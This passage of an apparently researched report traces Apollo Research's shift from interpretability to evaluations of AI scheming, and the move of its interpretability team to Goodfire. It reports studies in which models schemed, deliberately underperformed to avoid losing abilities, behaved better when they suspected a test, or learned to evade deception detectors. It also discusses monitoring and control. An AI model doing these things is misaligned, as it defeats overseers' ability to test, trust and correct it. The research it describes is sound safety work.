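In a May 2024 review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) openly acknowledged mistakes, including trying to scale the Local Interaction Basis to large models before the team understood the toy models well enough. This followed quite naturally from the founding plan, in which scaling up was the way to fail fast. If researchers are still unsure how a method behaves on toy models, they cannot easily tell whether its failure on a language model comes from the theory, the code or the amount of data.

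The project was also too broad. The team had tried to develop a new theory of interpretability and a technique based on it in about nine months. It could not easily test the pieces separately, so it took longer than expected to find out whether the whole approach worked. The evaluations team was also too ambitious when it set out to show, from start to finish, how training a model on outcomes could make it deceptive, and it had to scale the project down drastically.

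Apollo had also kept its interpretability work secret for the first six months. Apollo Research (2023) had explained that July that it would follow a policy of "differential publishing", deciding how widely to share each project by weighing the benefits, such as criticism from other researchers and safety tools that AI companies could use, against the risks. The main worry about interpretability was that a real insight into how networks work might speed up AI progress more than it improved safety.

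Secrecy hurt Apollo more than it had expected, because the team went without outside feedback. Sharkey had seen quick, rough publication work well at Conjecture. In 2024 Apollo was still unsure whether secrecy had been the wrong decision given what it knew at the time. It intended to be more open, but it has kept the policy and starts every new project at the highest level of secrecy. In the review, Apollo also regretted going nine months without official advisers. It had appointed three by April 2024, including the interpretability researcher Tom McGrath.

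Apollo Research reported in its December 2024 update that it had acted on these lessons by sharing work earlier, which had helped, and by narrowing its projects. The team had spent six months developing parameter decomposition on toy models designed to test particular choices in the method. This was a sounder way to work, but it meant that a year and a half after its launch, Apollo had not yet tried its most original interpretability method on a real language model.

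Apollo reported in its first-year review that fundraising took far more of its leaders' time than they had expected, and that some promising candidates took industry jobs because Apollo could not match the salaries or make firm offers quickly enough. In December 2024 it was still looking for philanthropists who would make recurring commitments of at least a million dollars.

Even so, the December update contained no sign that Apollo planned to give up interpretability. Its leaders thought most interpretability research followed the AI companies' choices too closely, and that an organisation outside those companies should develop new methods and look for flaws in existing ones. They wanted Apollo to be that organisation and were looking for a large funder. In 2025 they chose evaluations instead, and Apollo's current research page, *A Science of Scheming*, describes research on scheming and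 tests of models before their release.

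## Why Apollo Research chose evaluations over interpretability

In December 2024 Apollo's leaders wanted to enlarge their interpretability team, but by spring 2025 the team was leaving. Nobody has publicly described a new setback in the team's research during those months, and *Apollo Research (org)*, an index of Apollo's posts on LessWrong, shows that the team announced its parameter decomposition method on 25 January 2025. The bigger changes were in evaluations, Apollo's other main line of work. The evaluations team had found early signs of scheming in leading models, and AI companies and governments wanted someone to test for it.

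### Sharkey's account

Lee Sharkey, who led Apollo's interpretability team, gave the most direct account of the decision in an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He said it had seemed better at that point for Apollo to "really double down on the evals side of things". He said this left his team "a bit in the lurch", but that everyone agreed it was the right step. Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, to continue the same research.

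Sharkey had reasons to be tactful because he was still somewhat involved with Apollo, but as a co-founder and its chief strategy officer, he was well placed to know how the decision came about. He was happy with his team's interpretability work and chose to continue it elsewhere, and he did not say that interpretability had disappointed him. We can therefore infer from his agreement what he thought Apollo should work on, but very little about whether he thought interpretability would succeed.

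Money helps explain where the team went. Goodfire announced on 17 April 2025 that it had raised $50 million. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, contrasted this money for staff and computing power with Apollo's philanthropic funding, and Sharkey agreed that private capital could make a big difference.

It is less clear that a shortage of money forced Apollo to choose. In December 2024, Apollo reported that it had hired five people in six months, kept spending within 3 per cent of budget and maintained about nine months of reserves. Those reserves offered little security for research that might take years. But Apollo also had income from contracts with governments and AI companies, which probably made evaluations easier to pay for than basic research on neural networks.

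### Hobbhahn's argument from short timelines

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, does not seem to have publicly explained the decision, but his views at the time are fairly clear from a post he published at the beginning of January 2025. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) considered it plausible that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He asked what such a company should do if it took the risks seriously but would accept no more than three months' delay.

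Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in interpretability before then. He divided the company's safety work into two layers. The first included evaluations, monitoring, AI control, computer security and a much better understanding of scheming, and he thought any plan without it would very likely end in catastrophe. He put fundamental interpretability research in the second layer, which he considered important but less urgent. He wanted people to continue that research but called relying on it "too risky of a bet" if time was short.

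This argument depends on timing. A method that will be excellent after eight more years of work is a good investment if dangerous AI is 15 years away, but a poor one if it is three years away. Someone who expected slower progress in AI could accept everything Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability and still prioritize it.

He still supported some methods that look inside a model. Simple probes were in the first layer, because a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost. He also wanted someone to train a sparse autoencoder on a leading model and use it to build the best possible detector of bad behaviour. He put off the attempt to understand networks from the ground up, which was what Sharkey's team mainly did.

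Evidence about models' thinking had also become easier to get, because newer models wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they answered. Hobbhahn thought the field was very lucky to have this, and he made monitoring the chain of thought the main defence for as long as it stayed readable and accurate. It served some of the purposes that Apollo's founders had intended for interpretability, without anyone having to decode a network's activity.

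Hobbhahn wrote that the post was his personal opinion. He thanked Braun, from the interpretability team, and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, among others, for comments. He also took his definition of AI control from Redwood and wanted AI companies to do a hundred times as much control work. Apollo's and Redwood's views on interpretability are therefore not entirely independent, and counting them as if they were would exaggerate the evidence.

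He was blunter in September 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. He listed the defences a company might combine against scheming, and said interpretability "currently doesn't really work" and would have to wait. He thought mechanistic interpretability was slightly overrepresented in AI safety compared with research on scheming, but he said the same of tests of what models can do. He also thought AI safety as a whole could easily absorb a hundred times more people. He said all this months after the team had left, so he may partly have wanted to justify the choice. The January post is better evidence of his reasons, although he does not discuss Apollo's staffing in it.

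### Scheming becomes something to measure

Apollo Research's evaluations team spent much of 2024 testing whether models could scheme at all. Apollo lists 16 reports on models tested before release between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. The table includes half of the reports.

| Date | Model | What Apollo reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
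| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Has the basic abilities needed for simple scheming |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Capable of basic scheming, and used it as a strategy in tests |
| May 2025 | Early version of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Some deliberate underperformance; strong signs of recognising tests |
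| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| May 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | Recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had studied |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |

The first three rows cover only four months, during which Apollo went from thinking GPT-4o could not scheme well to observing o1 scheme.

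On 5 December 2024, the same day as its o1 report, Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a study of six leading models. "In-context" means that a model gets its goal from the material it is given, and learns there that the goal conflicts with what its developers want, so it needs no hidden goal from training. When the researchers strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal and that goal clashed with their overseers' wishes, several of the six schemed.

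Because the researchers strongly nudged the models, the study mainly shows what the models could do and gives much less evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. One part is harder to dismiss because the researchers did not give the models a goal. The models found out during a task that they would lose their mathematical ability if they did too well on a test, and some deliberately got answers wrong. Hobbhahn told Wiblin that these models seemed to care about keeping their abilities, although nobody had instructed them to. The models may instead have guessed what kind of story they were in and acted it out.

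The study also changed the evaluations team's plans. Apollo had identified three arguments a developer could use to show that a model was safe from scheming: the model cannot scheme, it can scheme but cannot do serious harm, or the developer's safeguards would stop it. Until about November 2024, the team had mostly built tests for the first argument. After the study, it concluded that developers could no longer rely on that argument in general. It planned to spend the next six months testing whether models could sabotage AI research inside a company, and to start shifting towards tests of safeguards in about the second quarter of 2025. The team therefore had a full programme of new work when Apollo had to decide where to grow.

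Outsiders were interested too. *TIME*, *The Times*, TechCrunch and The Information covered the findings. Apollo was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. It had also been invited to a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and to the French government's AI summit in February 2025.

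Interpretability had no comparable customers. In an April 2024 introduction to its paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo still called evaluations based on interpretability a core part of its vision. But interpretability methods were not yet good enough for the newest models, and auditors would have needed access to those models' internals to use the methods. Behavioural tests need much less access, and Hobbhahn told Wiblin that people outside the AI companies could do useful evaluations without much computing power.

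### Training models not to scheme

Apollo's evaluations also led to a joint project with OpenAI on preventing scheming, which the two published in September 2025. Hobbhahn (2025) described in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* how the researchers applied deliberative alignment to OpenAI's production models o3 and o4-mini. In this method, a model learns a set of written rules and practises reasoning about them before it acts. The rules prohibited lying, deliberate underperformance and other covert violations.

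The researchers trained the models on a narrow set of situations and tested them in 26 others. The new rules carried over to these situations, where o3's rate of covert violations fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. In some of the remaining violations, though, the model made up a principle that permitted it to scheme, or reasoned correctly that it should not lie and then lied anyway.

A bigger difficulty was that some models recognised the tests. In about 2 per cent of cases before the training and 4 per cent after it, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers removed such thoughts from the written reasoning, the rate of scheming rose from 13 to 24 per cent. Inserting them lowered the rate by a quarter. Some of the good behaviour in tests therefore depended on the model suspecting that it was being tested.

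Hobbhahn compared the problem to training traders at a hedge fund. If the fund runs compliance workshops but promotes people for profits, traders may learn to recognise inspections and hide their violations. He thought only a minority of the improvement in the OpenAI project came from models recognising tests, but he based that judgement on what the models wrote. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would look like a well-behaved one, and researchers might have to examine its internal activity to tell the difference.

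Hobbhahn did not think the method would work on superintelligent systems, and he described the covert violations in the study as much simpler than the long-term scheming that worried him. Even so, the project brought Apollo closer to leading models than its interpretability research had. Hobbhahn said Apollo was the first outside organisation able to study and document OpenAI's hidden chains of thought. OpenAI treated the project as science, separate from its work on commercial products, and intended to assign more staff to the subject.

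### Becoming a company

In December 2024 Apollo was preparing to leave its fiscal sponsor, and a new charity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had just gained nonprofit status in the United States. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Its founding plan had mentioned such a company as an option in 2023, and Apollo said it had always told the foundations that funded it that this might happen.

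The new company hired a valuation firm to price the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, and paid that price. Apollo had not yet decided exactly what would become of the nonprofit, but it said the remaining money would support the same mission, for example through research on scheming or work to build up the field of evaluations.

The venture capital firm 50Y led the first round of investment. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The money would fund a new product team, which would start with tools for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy would continue to pay for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

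Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors". These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting that very powerful AI could arrive soon. Mission directors will be a minority, so they cannot outvote the rest of the board. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

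Hobbhahn gave his reasons in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post that accompanied the announcement. He argued that customers' needs and the prevention of extreme risks had begun to overlap. Since late 2024, he wrote, early versions of long-predicted failures had appeared in real models, and companies deploying AI agents had to deal with some of them. A well-calibrated monitor that catches an agent leaking a customer's data could later help catch an agent that schemes. He also expected researchers to automate more of their safety work, at a cost of perhaps $10 million to $100 million in computing power in 2026 or 2027.

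In the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn thought venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average, which matters when an organisation needs money for computing power quickly. He also said more about the weak points of his argument. The whole case depends on lessons from today's systems carrying over to much more powerful ones, and he advised anyone who doubted this not to be convinced. He wrote that products would be "an actively bad idea" if customers' demands and safety diverged, because they would pull an organisation away from the work that mattered most. He expected broad demand for monitoring but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this.

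One reader worried that monitors would mostly make AI more reliable for business, and so make powerful models more profitable to develop. Hobbhahn replied that Apollo had considered this at length before deciding to build them. He thought monitors were unlikely to speed up development of the most advanced AI, because hundreds of people were already working on that full-time. His reply addresses technical progress better than it addresses the reader's concern about profits.

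Commercial considerations may have played some part in Apollo's choice, since Hobbhahn said that Apollo had thought a lot about products during 2025, the year the interpretability team left. But they don't seem to explain why it chose evaluations over interpretability. Hobbhahn also listed mechanistic interpretability among the fields well suited to safety products, with Goodfire as his example, and investors were evidently willing to fund such work. In Hobbhahn's view a company could do either kind of work, and Apollo already had the experience and contacts for evaluations.

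### From testing models to explaining scheming

Apollo Research chose evaluations over interpretability, but evaluations did not stay at the top of its research agenda for long. Its *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026), published the day before the conversion announcement, argued that Apollo needed to find out what causes scheming and whether those causes become stronger as models grow. By May, Apollo described evaluations as its second priority in research on scheming. Evaluations could show what current models did, but developers could not use them to predict what the next generation would do.

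The agenda focuses on the point when AI systems can advance AI research without people who deeply understand the advances, and produce too much work for people to supervise. If such a system schemed, it could pass its unwanted goals on to its successors. Apollo expects three pressures toward scheming. Long tasks reward models for acquiring resources and misleading others. Imperfect oversight rewards misbehaviour that goes undetected. Models may also behave well in training only because they have worked out what their graders want.

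Apollo chose to work on the third pressure because researchers understand it least. Its plan begins with "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how to satisfy whoever or whatever is scoring it. Researchers can study this without knowing the model's ultimate goals.

1. They develop ways to measure how much a model cares about pleasing its graders.
2. They build training set-ups in which reasoning about the grader goes together with high reward, and track how that reasoning spreads.
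3. They look for effects that become stronger with larger models or more varied training.
4. They extend the results to models that game their oversight in order to protect a hidden goal.

Apollo illustrates the third step with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, gaming the grader is at first harder for an AI to learn than doing the task properly, but an AI that learns it in one training environment becomes more likely to try it in others. With enough environments, even a small initial tendency can grow until gaming dominates. Apollo presents this as hypothetical, and real training may not follow this pattern. An early result suggests that the concern is reasonable. In July 2026, Apollo's researchers reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, makes production models more inclined to seek reward from whatever they believe is grading them.

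Like interpretability, this programme aims to explain models' behaviour and predict it in untested circumstances. Its focus is mainly on how training shapes a model, whereas Sharkey's team had looked for explanations in the finished network's weights.

The other new programme is monitoring. Apollo's product, Watcher, lets a company set limits on what its coding agents may do, blocks unwanted actions as they happen and analyses past failures. A research group works alongside the product group and uses what it learns from real deployments. In *From Research to Product*, Apollo Research describes one of its studies, which compared 16 language models as monitors. The models read records of coding agents' work, covering five kinds of failure, and scored how serious any problem was from 1 to 10. In July 2026 Apollo also described testing Anthropic's system for deciding which actions its coding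 agents may take.

### What remains of the work on internals

The monitors in that study read what agents write and do, not their internal activity. Apollo's May 2026 update describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance but mentions no interpretability team. Some work on internals may continue within the scheming research. The January agenda lists three ways to keep evaluations informative when models recognise tests: "white-box interventions" (changing something inside the model), making tests more realistic, and giving models false beliefs about their situation. Apollo expects none of them to work indefinitely.

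Apollo originally argued for interpretability because it expected behavioural evaluations to stop working eventually, and models' growing ability to recognise tests has strengthened that argument. On 30 September 2026, in a post about Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate, Apollo warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. The same day, it published principles for "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators would have deep and lasting access to an AI developer.

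## Where the interpretability researchers went

Three members of Apollo's interpretability team moved together to Goodfire in 2025 and extended parameter decomposition from toy networks to a small language model. Others from Apollo and Redwood went to Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team has since become less ambitious about reverse-engineering. The research continued after Apollo and Redwood gave it up, but much of it now takes place inside companies.

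### Who moved where

| Researcher | Earlier interpretability work | Later employer | Main work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture, then Apollo | Goodfire, from 2025 | Parameter decomposition |
| Dan Braun | Conjecture, then Apollo | Goodfire, from 2025 | Parameter decomposition |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo | Goodfire, from 2025 | Parameter decomposition and its theory |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Apollo | FAR.AI until February 2026, then Google DeepMind | Probes, toy models, networks with readable weights |
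| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo | Google DeepMind, by December 2025 | Interpretability for specific safety problems |
| Arthur Conmy | Redwood's study of GPT-2 small | Google DeepMind, by December 2025 | Interpretability for specific safety problems |
| Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood | Stayed at Redwood | AI control |

People who still publish on interpretability are the easiest to trace, so the table probably overstates how many stayed in the field.

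Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that he had introduced Goodfire's co-founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other. McGrath had led a research team at Google DeepMind and was one of Apollo's first official advisers. Goodfire was therefore an obvious place for Sharkey's team to go when Apollo decided to concentrate on evaluations.

Heimersheim went first to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and then to Google DeepMind. He has also worked on a different way to make weights understandable: training a network whose weights are mostly zero, then interpreting the ones that remain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found a single short description of what a weight is for in only 12 to 31 per cent of cases.

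Chughtai and Conmy joined Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which was also changing course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that over the past year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They now pick problems that bear directly on making powerful AI safe, favour those that suit their skills and measure progress by experiment. The announcement came exactly two years after Nanda's debate with Redwood, in which Shlegeris and Greenblatt asked for measurable progress on some task. Chughtai and Conmy are still interpretability researchers, but their team has given up much of the ambition that Redwood and Apollo started with.

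### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Sharkey's team kept that ambition. In June 2025 it published its first paper from Goodfire, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, although Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it at Apollo. The new method changed the shape of the components, the way to judge which ones matter and the test they have to pass.

In Apollo's original method, every component had a value for each weight in the network, so a thousand components took a thousand times as much memory as the network. The new method splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output, so it can be stored as two lists of numbers. A 3,072-by-768 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of the same size needs only 3,072 + 768 = 3,840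 numbers. The researchers allow more components than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network in superposition may perform more operations than it has dimensions. If several components always work together, researchers can group them afterwards.

The original method also required researchers to guess k, the number of components active on a typical input, and to estimate importance from the effect of tiny changes. The new one has a small neural network for each component, which predicts its causal importance g on the current input. A g of 0 means that the component can be removed without changing the output, and a g of 1 means that it has to stay. The researchers then multiply the component by

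m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. With g = 0.8 it keeps between 80 and 100 per cent, and with g = 0 it may end up anywhere between absent and fully present.

Training penalises any difference between the output of this randomly weakened network and the original output, and it also penalises high values of g. If the small networks rated every component 1, the output would match the original, but the second penalty would be as large as possible. Rating a necessary component 0 would lower that penalty, but the random weakening would then change the output and raise the first penalty. A component therefore gets a high rating only on inputs for which the original network needs it.

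If the unimportant components were switched off completely, training could create a separate narrow component for every kind of input, each repeating part of what the others do, and switch on only one at a time. Randomly weakening the unimportant components instead leaves many of these duplicates partly on at once, so the output is too large and points in the wrong direction. This discourages the splitting into ever finer features that had bothered Sharkey about sparse autoencoders.

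On the small network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers, the new components had 99 per cent of the correct length, up from 89 per cent with the original method. The researchers then made the network harder to decompose by inserting a matrix that passes the two numbers through unchanged. The correct decomposition then has seven components, five for the inputs and two for the added matrix, which has rank 2. The new method found those seven and left its spare components close to zero, while the original method failed. The original method had also worked poorly on networks of more than two layers. The new one could decompose a network that spreads 102 calculations over three layers.

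The new method also contradicted one of Apollo's earlier results. In the network that performs 100 calculations with 50 neurons, the original method divided both weight matrices into about 100 components. The new method did the same for the matrix leading into the neurons but treated the matrix leading out as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier answer was wrong because they had chosen k badly. They had not been sure which answer to expect, although they had built the network themselves.

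This toy network may be a worse test than it looked, because methods for real models need to be tested on toys whose workings people know, and researchers had partly misunderstood this one. A study that Heimersheim co-wrote at FAR.AI concluded in December 2025 that the network's apparent success came from an accidental mixing of its training targets, not from fitting extra calculations into too few neurons.

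Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a plain-language account of the method, acknowledged other limits. The results still depended noticeably on the training settings. If the penalty on importance is too weak, one input activates many components, and if it is too strong, the importance values shrink and the output suffers. The team had also tried the method only on models where it knew what to look for.

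### From toy networks to a language model

Other researchers soon tried the method on transformers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy model and to part of GPT-2 small. The team at Goodfire and several collaborators then decomposed all of a language model except the tables that convert text to numbers and back. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the results in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on 5 May 2026.

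The researchers had trained the model themselves. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the conversion tables. GPT-2 small, which was already a small model in 2019, has about three times as many outside its tables. The researchers allowed the method up to 38,912 rank-one components across the model's 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 were in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, at each position in a text.

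The main change to the method was a tougher test of whether components are unimportant. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one does, so neither is unimportant. With thousands of components, weakening them at random may never find the combinations that do the most damage. The new version searches for these combinations by adjusting the strengths of the supposedly unimportant components, step by step, in whichever direction makes the output worse. It then trains the components to withstand these adjustments. Shlegeris had suggested a similar remedy for causal scrubbing.

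The team also added a penalty on components that are important too often, because some had been doing two unrelated jobs.

The next table shows how well the components reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it performed as well as the components. Every row except the first leaves out the small part of the weights that the components do not capture.

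| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the components nearly add up to the original model. The fourth row matters more for understanding the model, because a person would want to read only the 205 or so important components. With only those, the model performs as it did about an eighth of the way through training, so the explanation could be missing much of what it learned after that. Replacing GPT-4's activity at one point with features from a large dictionary caused a similar loss in performance. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the matrices in every layer, which is harder, but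 their model was also far smaller, so the comparison is rough. By the standard Greenblatt set in the debate with Nanda, the loss is still large.

The components also reproduced the original predictions poorly under sustained attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from those predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, when the output bore little resemblance to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good explanation has to survive unlimited attack, since the worst combinations are extremely rare, though they suspect that much better results are possible. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to describe ordinary behaviour, but an auditor looking for a mechanism that a model seldom uses would want stronger reasons for ignoring the other 98 per cent of the components.

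The comparison with other methods was encouraging but mixed. The team trained transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to imitate what a layer does. At first, the new components reproduced the model more accurately for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the team trained both methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders then did worse when tested on an objective they hadn't been trained on. After the team discarded new components of very low importance, a language model rated the rest about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features.

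The evidence on splitting was clearer. When the team varied the space for components from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted by a stricter rule than the figure of 10,000). Transcoders, by contrast, filled almost all the space they had.

Parameter decomposition can also explain work that several attention heads share, whereas Redwood's account of GPT-2 small treated single heads as the basic units. In the second layer of their own model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components, spread over the layer's heads, that directs attention to the most recent words. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other components of the same matrix made little difference. In another experiment, the team changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing one component by hand.

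These are real advances, but they were made on toy networks and the behaviours are simple. The two that the team traced in most detail were choosing between "his" and "her" and closing brackets. Apollo had wanted interpretability to catch deception in the strongest models, and a four-layer network is not a plausible place to look for scheming.

The team is more optimistic about the next step, and described the approach in a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Others have begun to try this. In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* reported training several kinds of parameter decomposition, including Goodfire's, on weights from models as large as Qwen-3-8B, more than a hundred times the size of Goodfire's test model.

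Sharkey is less certain that components of this kind are the right thing to look for. In a notice for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, he writes that the team is not yet confident it has the right type of description. He suspects that the right description partly involves the curved shapes that a model's activity traces out, which might describe its calculations more briefly than a list of components.

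### Lost capacity or better funding

These moves can be seen as a loss of capacity for AI safety. Apollo's leaders had wanted a strong interpretability team outside the AI companies. Apollo spent two years building one and then gave it up, and the members now work for at least two employers. Redwood's two most senior researchers left interpretability altogether.

The work also moved to where the money and computing power were. Apollo started in 2023 $1.4 million short of its first-year budget, while Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* came in April 2025, less than a year after the company's founding. Menlo Ventures led that round, and Anthropic also invested. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the second round, which also included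 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Juniper Ventures, one of the firms that had just invested in Apollo. That same month, Goodfire described how it collected the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model.

The second reading fits Sharkey's team better. The same three people continued the same line of research, and within a year of their first paper at Goodfire they had decomposed a language model. They also had more help. The 2026 paper had eight authors, of whom four worked at Goodfire, three were affiliated with MATS and one, Linda Linsefors, was independent. Sharkey and Bushnaq still recruit newcomers through MATS, so the skills that Apollo's team developed are spreading.

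The effect of the computing power is less clear. A model of 67 million parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and Apollo's team had already studied GPT-2 small with other methods. The largest improvements came from better ideas, several of which the team had developed before leaving Apollo. Computing power should matter more if the team now moves to large models. Apollo lost job candidates to industry salaries, but there is no public evidence that pay drew Sharkey's team away. The team needed somewhere to continue its work, and Goodfire could afford to employ them.

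Philanthropy also paid for some of the work published under Goodfire's name. Goodfire thanked Apollo, where much of the groundwork for the 2025 method was done, and Coefficient Giving gave Linsefors a grant while she worked on that method's successor. In this case donors funded the research at its riskiest stage, when it worked only on toy networks, and investors took over once the methods began to look useful. That is a respectable outcome for a grant, even though the organisation that received it no longer does the work.

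The argument that research capacity was lost is stronger at Google DeepMind. Chughtai and Conmy presumably have better access to large models there than a small nonprofit could offer, yet their team has moved away from full reverse-engineering. More computing power did not settle the doubts about that approach. Apollo's plan to combine behavioural and internal tests in one organisation also ended when its interpretability team left, and progress at Goodfire cannot replace that combination.

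### What changes when investors own the work

Publication has suffered less than one might expect. Goodfire released the code for both new methods and listed at least nine pieces of research between 5 May and 11 June 2026. Apollo, which had charitable status, kept its interpretability work secret for its first six months. But a company has commercial reasons for secrecy, and its list of publications does not show what it keeps back for customers.

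The choice of problems has changed more. Goodfire offers customers a platform for examining, reshaping and monitoring models, mainly to control what a model learns and to extract scientific knowledge from models that have learned things people do not know. In its February announcement, Goodfire reported finding a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft. This work is valuable, but Apollo's founders would not have chosen it as a way to catch deceptive AI.

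Other projects are closer to safety. In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for detecting when a model identifies its situation as a possible test. Test awareness of this kind has been a problem in Apollo's evaluations. In September the nonprofit Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Commercial and safety interests overlap in such work, much as Marius Hobbhahn argued they would when he defended Apollo's own turn to products.

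Commercial and safety goals can also conflict. Goodfire has used interpretability during training to halve the rate at which a language model makes things up. Customers want that, but training a model against a detector may teach it to evade the detector. Heimersheim co-wrote a FAR.AI study, published in February 2026, in which models trained against deception detectors sometimes changed their internal activity to avoid detection, or wrote justifications that got their deceptive answers past the detector. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model suppressed both behaviors. A company that sells such training has to use safeguards of this kind even when the product works well without them.

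Goodfire is a public benefit corporation and says safety is fundamental to its mission. In his notice for MATS, Sharkey still gives safety as his first reason for doing interpretability. He believes that understanding what AI systems are thinking is one of the few ways to get assurances about dangers such as deception. Neither statement shows how the company would choose if a profitable project and a safer one needed the same researchers.

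Goodfire also gains when people believe that models are understandable. In October 2026 one of its researchers, Nick Cammarata, attracted wide attention with a 26,000-word essay arguing that networks may be much less tangled than they look. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, which concluded that a neuron responding to both cats and cars had unrelated triggers. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Newsroom America (2026) reported that one researcher called the essay the year's most important AI paper, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, objected that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Nothing suggests that investors prompted the essay, and Cammarata had been a pessimist for years. Still, because Goodfire sells interpretability, outsiders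 will have to discount its optimism in a way they did not have to with Apollo.

Ownership matters most when Goodfire judges other companies' models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and Apollo Research would be among four outside organisations assessing its models from within. Apollo explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned or under control. Apollo's former interpretability researchers and its evaluators may therefore contribute to the same audit as employees of different companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,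 Sam Altman, had promised in September.

This role is awkward for Goodfire because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns part of it, and OpenAI may be a potential buyer. In November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* that OpenAI had considered buying the company. It also reported that Altman had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but an assessor still has a reason to be gentle with a possible buyer. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, it would own the team that Apollo had built to audit AI companies from outside.

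## Nonprofits that kept interpretability or took it up

Finding out why organisations leave interpretability requires comparing Redwood, Conjecture and Apollo with organisations that stayed, because the two groups may have the same traits. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the most useful comparison. It started in 2022, has received money from the same large funder as Redwood and Apollo, and still studies what happens inside models. Several smaller groups have also continued interpretability research, including Timaeus, the Alignment Research Center and Transluce.

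### One strand among many at FAR.AI

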